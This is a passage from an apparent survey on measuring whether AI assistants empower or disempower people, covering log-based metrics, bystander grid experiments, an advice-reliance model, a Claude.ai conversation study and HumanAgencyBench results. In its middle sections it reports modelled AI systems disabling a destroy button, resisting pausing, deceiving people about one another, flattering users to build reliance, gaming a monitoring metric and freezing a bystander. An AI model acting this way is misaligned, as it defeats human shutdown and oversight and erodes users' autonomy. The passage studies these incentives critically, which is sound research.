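Capability depends on what would happen if the person pursued each goal, including goals they never had, so logs alone can't supply it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor from two numbers that logs can supply. The first, P, is the share of runs in which people got what they pursued. The second, q, is the share of all the listed goals that an average run satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. This is how often a run would satisfy a goal picked at random. Goal revelation is then at least

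P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

The formula measures how far the success rate is from the chance rate, and it gives zero if they are equal. It uses only whether each run satisfied the goal. Ignoring everything else can't add information, so the result can't be too high. Unlike the floor from attainment, the formula allows goals to overlap.

To apply this to a coding assistant, a developer could list eight features that programmers often want in a certain kind of program and write a test for each. Each programmer would record which feature they wanted before starting, and the developer would run all eight tests on every finished program. Suppose 80% of programs have the feature the programmer wanted, and the average program has two of the eight. Then P is 0.8, q is 0.25 and the floor is 0.96 bits, out of a possible 3.

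Now suppose that after an update, 80% of programs still have the wanted feature, but the average program has five of the eight. The chance rate q rises to 0.625 and the floor drops to 0.10 bits. The assistant may now be adding the same features for everyone, but the success rate alone would not reveal this, because programmers still get what they want as often as before.

The formula assumes that all goals are equally common, so the developer would need to weight the sessions to make each goal count equally. Otherwise, an assistant that gave everyone the most popular feature could seem to be responding to each programmer. The floor is also above zero when people do worse than chance. With two opposite preferences, as in the conference test, q is 0.5, and success rates of 90% and 10% both give a floor of 0.53 bits.

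For these reasons, P and q are probably more useful to a developer than the floor calculated from them. P directly measures how often people succeed, while the floor is only a lower bound on goal revelation, which can be high even when everyone fails. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also recommend using the floor only for monitoring, because rewarding an assistant for a measurement tends to corrupt the measurement. For example, an assistant might persuade programmers to record goals that are easy for it.

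### The cost of choosing goals

The power score W excludes the useless switches only because someone left them off the list of goals. If every final state counted as a goal, the switchboard would score 6 bits and the working doors 2.32, as under the 2005 definition of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the score, because some goals have many more variations than others. For example, listing ten shades of blue as separate goals would make the choice of shade worth 3.32 bits. As one alternative, they suggest treating every possible state as a goal, but this would bring back the switchboard problem.

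The model of the person can also be wrong. An assistant that overestimates someone's skill will conclude that they can reach goals that are beyond them. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking". Effective empowerment has an advantage because it is based on what people actually did. A developer could use a language model to predict how programmers would pursue each goal, but the simulated programmers in the tests of Empower accepted suggestions far more often than real ones did.

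One benefit of modelling people's mistakes is that it limits how many options an assistant offers. An assistant that maximized potential empowerment would offer as many as possible, while one that maximized W would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how strongly the person prefers better actions. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, and the person would pick the one they intended 53% of the time. With five options, they would choose correctly 83% of the time, but the menu would leave out 14 of the 19 goals.

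The assistant would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. Asking once for confirmation raises the person's capability for each goal from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly. Under potential empowerment, the assistant would have no reason to ask, because that measure assumes the person makes the best possible use of every action and so ignores mistakes.

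Other incentives are less welcome. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot would usually disable the destroy button, because people who used it would permanently lose the robot's help. It would normally leave the pause button working, unless it expected people to press it often or considered its help very valuable. In one numerical example, where the person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, the robot allowed pausing only if it expected the person to pause it less than about 9% of the time.

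The robot might also deceive people about one another. If two people would both do better by cooperating but don't trust each other, the robot could raise both their scores by convincing each that the other will cooperate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

Heitzig and Potham argue that these effects may not be undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power as the objective measures it. This argument works only if the objective captures everything that matters about power. In the pause-button model, an overconfident robot could refuse to be paused because it overestimated how much people needed it, and it would calculate that refusing increased human power. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between what people believe about one another and what the robot predicts,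 which would discourage some deception. The penalty would not correct the robot's overconfidence, and they call for independent testing of the whole approach.

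## Checking for lost influence in real use

An empowerment score for one user in one session can rise while people lose influence in ways it doesn't measure. The assistant may restrict what someone else can do, steer the user's choices through advice, or help the user do something they later regret. Researchers have studied harm to other people in simulated grids, steering through advice in a mathematical model, and actions that users later regretted in records of real conversations.

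### Losses to other people

A coding assistant that works for one developer might suggest changes to shared infrastructure that break other developers' work. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give this example and call the loss "bystander disempowerment". They define it by comparing two assistants:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant).

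J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over a run with later steps counting for less. D is J with the reference assistant minus J with the trained one. If J is 10 bits with the reference assistant and 7 with the trained one, D is 3 bits. Any positive D counts as disempowerment. In the tests, the reference assistant acted at random.

An assistant that maximizes only the user's empowerment has no reason to avoid actions that help the user but harm the bystander. Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander loses empowerment overall if the extra actions of this kind take away more than the assistant's other actions give back. For example, three extra actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits outweigh gains of up to 1 bit from other actions. This theorem is little more than arithmetic, because a developer can't use it to predict how often an assistant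 will take such actions.

To find out, Yang and colleagues generated 5-by-5 grids with walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walked towards their goals, and boxes could block both of them. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts for each type of assistant:

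| What the assistant could do | Empowerment objective | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are 2 to 5 percentage points, so the two objectives differ clearly only for the two most capable assistants. The goal-inference assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated these movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment score was calculated as if the bystander moved at random, so the assistant using that score had less reason to freeze anyone.

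Greater capability sometimes reduced harm. Under the empowerment objective, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move boxes from anywhere. It then had more ways to help the user and no longer had a body that could get in the way. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run.

The percentages are hard to interpret because any drop counts, however small. If training raised the bystander's empowerment as often as it lowered it, the rate would be 50%. Only the 96% rate is far above that. Where the rate was 27% or 31%, the bystander was no worse off than with the random assistant in about 70% of layouts.

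What counts as disempowerment also depends on the reference. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there. This counts as disempowerment because the reference is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box. The bystander would have had no more influence without an assistant.

The estimates also leave out part of the definition, namely how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander's next move. They look three steps ahead and assume that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random, so they measure only how good the bystander's position is. An assistant that promptly undid everything the bystander did could therefore seem almost harmless.

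One possible remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before they could reach a goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Training on the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward, so someone would have to decide how much each person's influence should count.

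None of these tests used a language model. They show that helping one person can disempower another, but they don't measure how often a coding assistant harms the user's colleagues.

### Losses through advice

A driver who asks an assistant for directions may stop checking them and, a year later, be unable to find the way alone. The assistant now chooses the route, even though the driver still steers and each turn leads to the same place as before.

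Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this kind of reliance. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The advisor's messages change ε:

next ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε).

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. The advisor can give the most helpful answer, which has an η of zero, or a slightly less useful message that builds reliance, for instance through flattery. The second choice lowers the user's approval by c in that round. But people who rely on an advisor criticize it less, so approval in each later round rises by α · ε. If reliance doesn't fade, an advisor that maximizes approval should start to build reliance when its discount factor γ exceeds c/(αη + c).

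In Oberman's example, c is 0.1, α is 1, η is 0.01 and γ is 0.95, above the threshold of 0.909. One reliance-building message at the start adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. After discounting, the total gain is 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 in a session of 16. Sending the message loses 0.1, so the best policy is to answer honestly in 15-round sessions and to build reliance in 16-round ones.

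The change at 16 rounds is tiny, because the advisor sends only one such message and ε reaches just 1%. If the relationship had no end, the same formulas imply that the advisor would send 64 such messages in a row, after which the person would follow its advice 47% of the time.

Measuring the information between actions and later states would not detect this loss. In the example, the person chooses in each round between a hard task they value and an easy alternative, and the world has only one state. Actions therefore carry no information about later states, and empowerment is zero for every ε. But the share of rounds in which the person is sure to do the valued task falls from 100% to 1 − ε.

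The same problem arises when actions do change the state. Suppose a driver reaches a fork and takes each road half the time. The turn gives 1 bit of information about the road, whether the driver chose it or the assistant picked it at random. We can detect the driver's loss of influence only by comparing the road with the driver's intention, which ordinary logs don't record. If the driver follows random advice half the time, the road matches the intention 75% of the time, and the intention gives only 0.19 bits of information about the road.

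Oberman therefore measures how much of what the person values they can secure no matter what the advisor recommends. This guaranteed amount falls as ε rises, even if the advisor always recommends what the person wants, because the person would be vulnerable if the advice changed. The standard is demanding, and Oberman's overall measure of loss subtracts a credit for an advisor that helps.

In the model, two safeguards would help. A fixed cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose, but the proven limit is loose. At γ = 0.95, the limit is informative only if the cap is below 5%. Clearing the advisor's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither safeguard reverses the effects of advice the person has already followed. Checking at release that people rarely follow the advice isn't enough, because later messages can increase ε.

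These results depend on an advisor that plans across many rounds to win approval. A language model trained on ratings of single answers may have much less incentive to make users rely on it. The example's numbers are illustrative and were not measured from real users. The analysis also omits people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

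A developer could measure reliance directly by randomizing advice between equally good options. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two suitable software libraries to half its users and the other to the rest. If users would otherwise split evenly but 80% choose the library it recommends, ε is 60%. Repeating the test with the same people weeks later would show whether their reliance had grown.

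### Losses in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for three kinds of harm:

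- **Reality distortion:** the assistant could lead the person to false beliefs, for example by confirming that neighbours and officials are conspiring against them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the person leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion:** the person leaves personal decisions or actions to the assistant, for example by sending a former partner a message that it wrote.

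Language models rated each conversation, which allowed the researchers to avoid reading private conversations. The approximate rates, most of them from Anthropic's summary, were:

| Distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
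| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column is probably an underestimate, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the assistant. The other columns depend on how accurate the ratings are. More than 95% of the ratings were within one severity level of a human rating, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones.

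About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The lower rate should give developers of coding assistants little reassurance, because the study wasn't designed to detect whether programmers were losing control of their programs. An initial filter removed purely technical conversations, and the study's definition excludes the loss of a skill unless the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values.

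Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. These ratings are the source of Anthropic's finding, mentioned earlier, that users tend to like potentially disempowering conversations until they act on the results. Positive ratings were above average for all three kinds of distortion potential. They dropped once users had acted, except among people who had apparently adopted false beliefs, who still rated the conversations favourably. User ratings can therefore reveal regret, but they are a poor way to detect a false belief that the user still holds.

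Training on ordinary preferences may not solve the problem either. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and generated up to 32 replies to each. They then selected the best reply using a preference model, a system that predicts which replies people will favour. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting from more replies did not substantially change how often the chosen reply was disempowering.

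An empowerment measure could also be wrong in these cases. Sending a message that ends a relationship has a large effect on what happens next, so it might raise the person's measured influence even if they regret it immediately.

### Testing the assistant's replies

Logs of real conversations exist only after people have started to use an assistant. HumanAgencyBench can test a model before release. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, used GPT-4.1 to write messages from simulated users and kept 500 for each of six behaviours. OpenAI's o3 graded the replies by starting from 10 points and deducting for specific faults. For example, a reply loses 7 points if it gives the full answer to a student who asked only for guidance. These are the scores for 25 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, as percentages:

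| Behaviour | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for crucial missing information | 24 | 0 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 81 (GPT-5 Thinking) |
| Respects the user's unusual values | 42 | 15 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) | 67 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Corrects a false claim without being asked | 40 | 13 (o3-mini) | 85 (GPT-5 Thinking) |
| Leaves major life decisions to the user | 39 | 2 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 81 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
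| Helps the user learn | 34 | 9 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 62 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| Declines to replace human relationships | 33 | 9 (Grok 3) | 94 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

No model did well on all six behaviours, and newer models weren't always better. The Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% on declining to replace human relationships, while the two Claude 4 models scored 13% and 24%. Averaging the six scores would hide this drop.

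Sturgeon and colleagues later tested nine models from 2026 on a sample of 600 messages. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An "autonomy" prompt told it to support the user's autonomy and not to take over important decisions. A "direct" prompt told it to follow requests efficiently and avoid unnecessary follow-up questions. The average scores were:

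| Model | No system prompt | Autonomy prompt | Direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9 | 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3 | 83.2 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 56.7 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.6 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.6 | 47.0 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7 | 48.7 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5 | 38.9 | 29.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.9 | 41.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.9 | 43.1 | 28.6 |

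The two Claude models led by more than 20 points under every prompt. The prompt had the largest effect on whether models left major decisions to the user, with an average difference of 30 points between the autonomy and direct prompts. A developer who tests a model without the product's own system prompt could therefore get a misleading result.

The grades also depend on judgements that people could dispute. In a study with 468 people, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Individual people agreed less with the average of the others, at 0.32. Some users would also rather get a quick answer than a clarifying question, or want an AI companion.

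Only some of the six behaviours have much to do with empowerment. Sturgeon and colleagues rated how relevant empowerment theory was to each, giving 10 out of 10 to helping the user learn and 0 to respecting unusual values. The tests also contain only one user message each, so they can't measure how reliance grows over time. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents a benchmark with multi-turn conversations, which is better suited to measuring this.

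### What each method observes

The methods need different data and observe different parts of the problem:

| Method | What it observes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment estimates from logs | How much actions change later observations | Logs from varied tasks, and a few hours of computing |
| Bystander test | How much an assistant changes another person's empowerment | A simulator, a reference assistant, and about three minutes of training per layout on one graphics card |
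| Advice model | What a person can secure whatever the advisor recommends | The person's values and reliance, which someone would have to measure |
| Conversation study | Signs of distorted beliefs, judgements and actions | Access to private conversations, and language models to read them |
| HumanAgencyBench | How a model replies to single messages | 3,000 replies and a language model to grade them |

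No published study appears to have calculated empowerment and applied one of the last two methods to the same conversations, so it is unknown whether a low empowerment score would predict a high disempowerment rating, or the reverse. HumanAgencyBench's current tests can't settle this because they end before the user acts on the reply. A comparison would need longer conversations and a record of what people did afterwards.

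### An order of checks

A team that trains an assistant on an empowerment objective could start with cheap simulations, then test the assistant with people. It should keep the results out of the training reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this for the log-based floor, and Sturgeon and colleagues recommend it for HumanAgencyBench.

1. **Check that users get what they want.** The team gives simulated users different hidden goals, with and without the assistant, and calculates the log-based floor as well as the success rate. If the assistant doesn't improve success, a higher empowerment score is no reason to continue.

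2. **Add a bystander.** A second simulated programmer works on the same project, with a hidden preference about a shared part of the code. Suppose the finished project matches this preference 90% of the time without the assistant and 70% of the time with it. The information that the preference and the project share then falls from 0.53 to 0.12 bits. A hundred runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect such a drop.

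3. **Test single replies.** The team runs HumanAgencyBench before and after training, using the product's system prompt, and compares each behaviour separately. If one score falls, someone should read the replies to see whether the change matters for this product. A coding assistant may have good reasons to ask few questions, but not to ignore a false assumption in the user's request.

4. **Run a trial that lasts several weeks.** A trial much longer than the 18-person study of Empower could measure reliance at the start and end by randomizing recommendations between equally good options. Occasional sessions without the assistant would show whether people could still do the work themselves. The team should also ask participants about their decisions again after they have seen the results.

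5. **Monitor real use.** Sharma and colleagues have published their classification prompts, which a team could adapt to its own product. Moderate cases are more useful than severe ones for comparing versions of an assistant. At the rates found on Claude.ai, 10,000 conversations would include about 88 with moderate potential for action distortion but only one or two with severe potential, too few to detect even a doubling. With users' consent, the team should also follow the same people across conversations, because Anthropic warns that safeguards for individual exchanges can miss patterns that develop over time.
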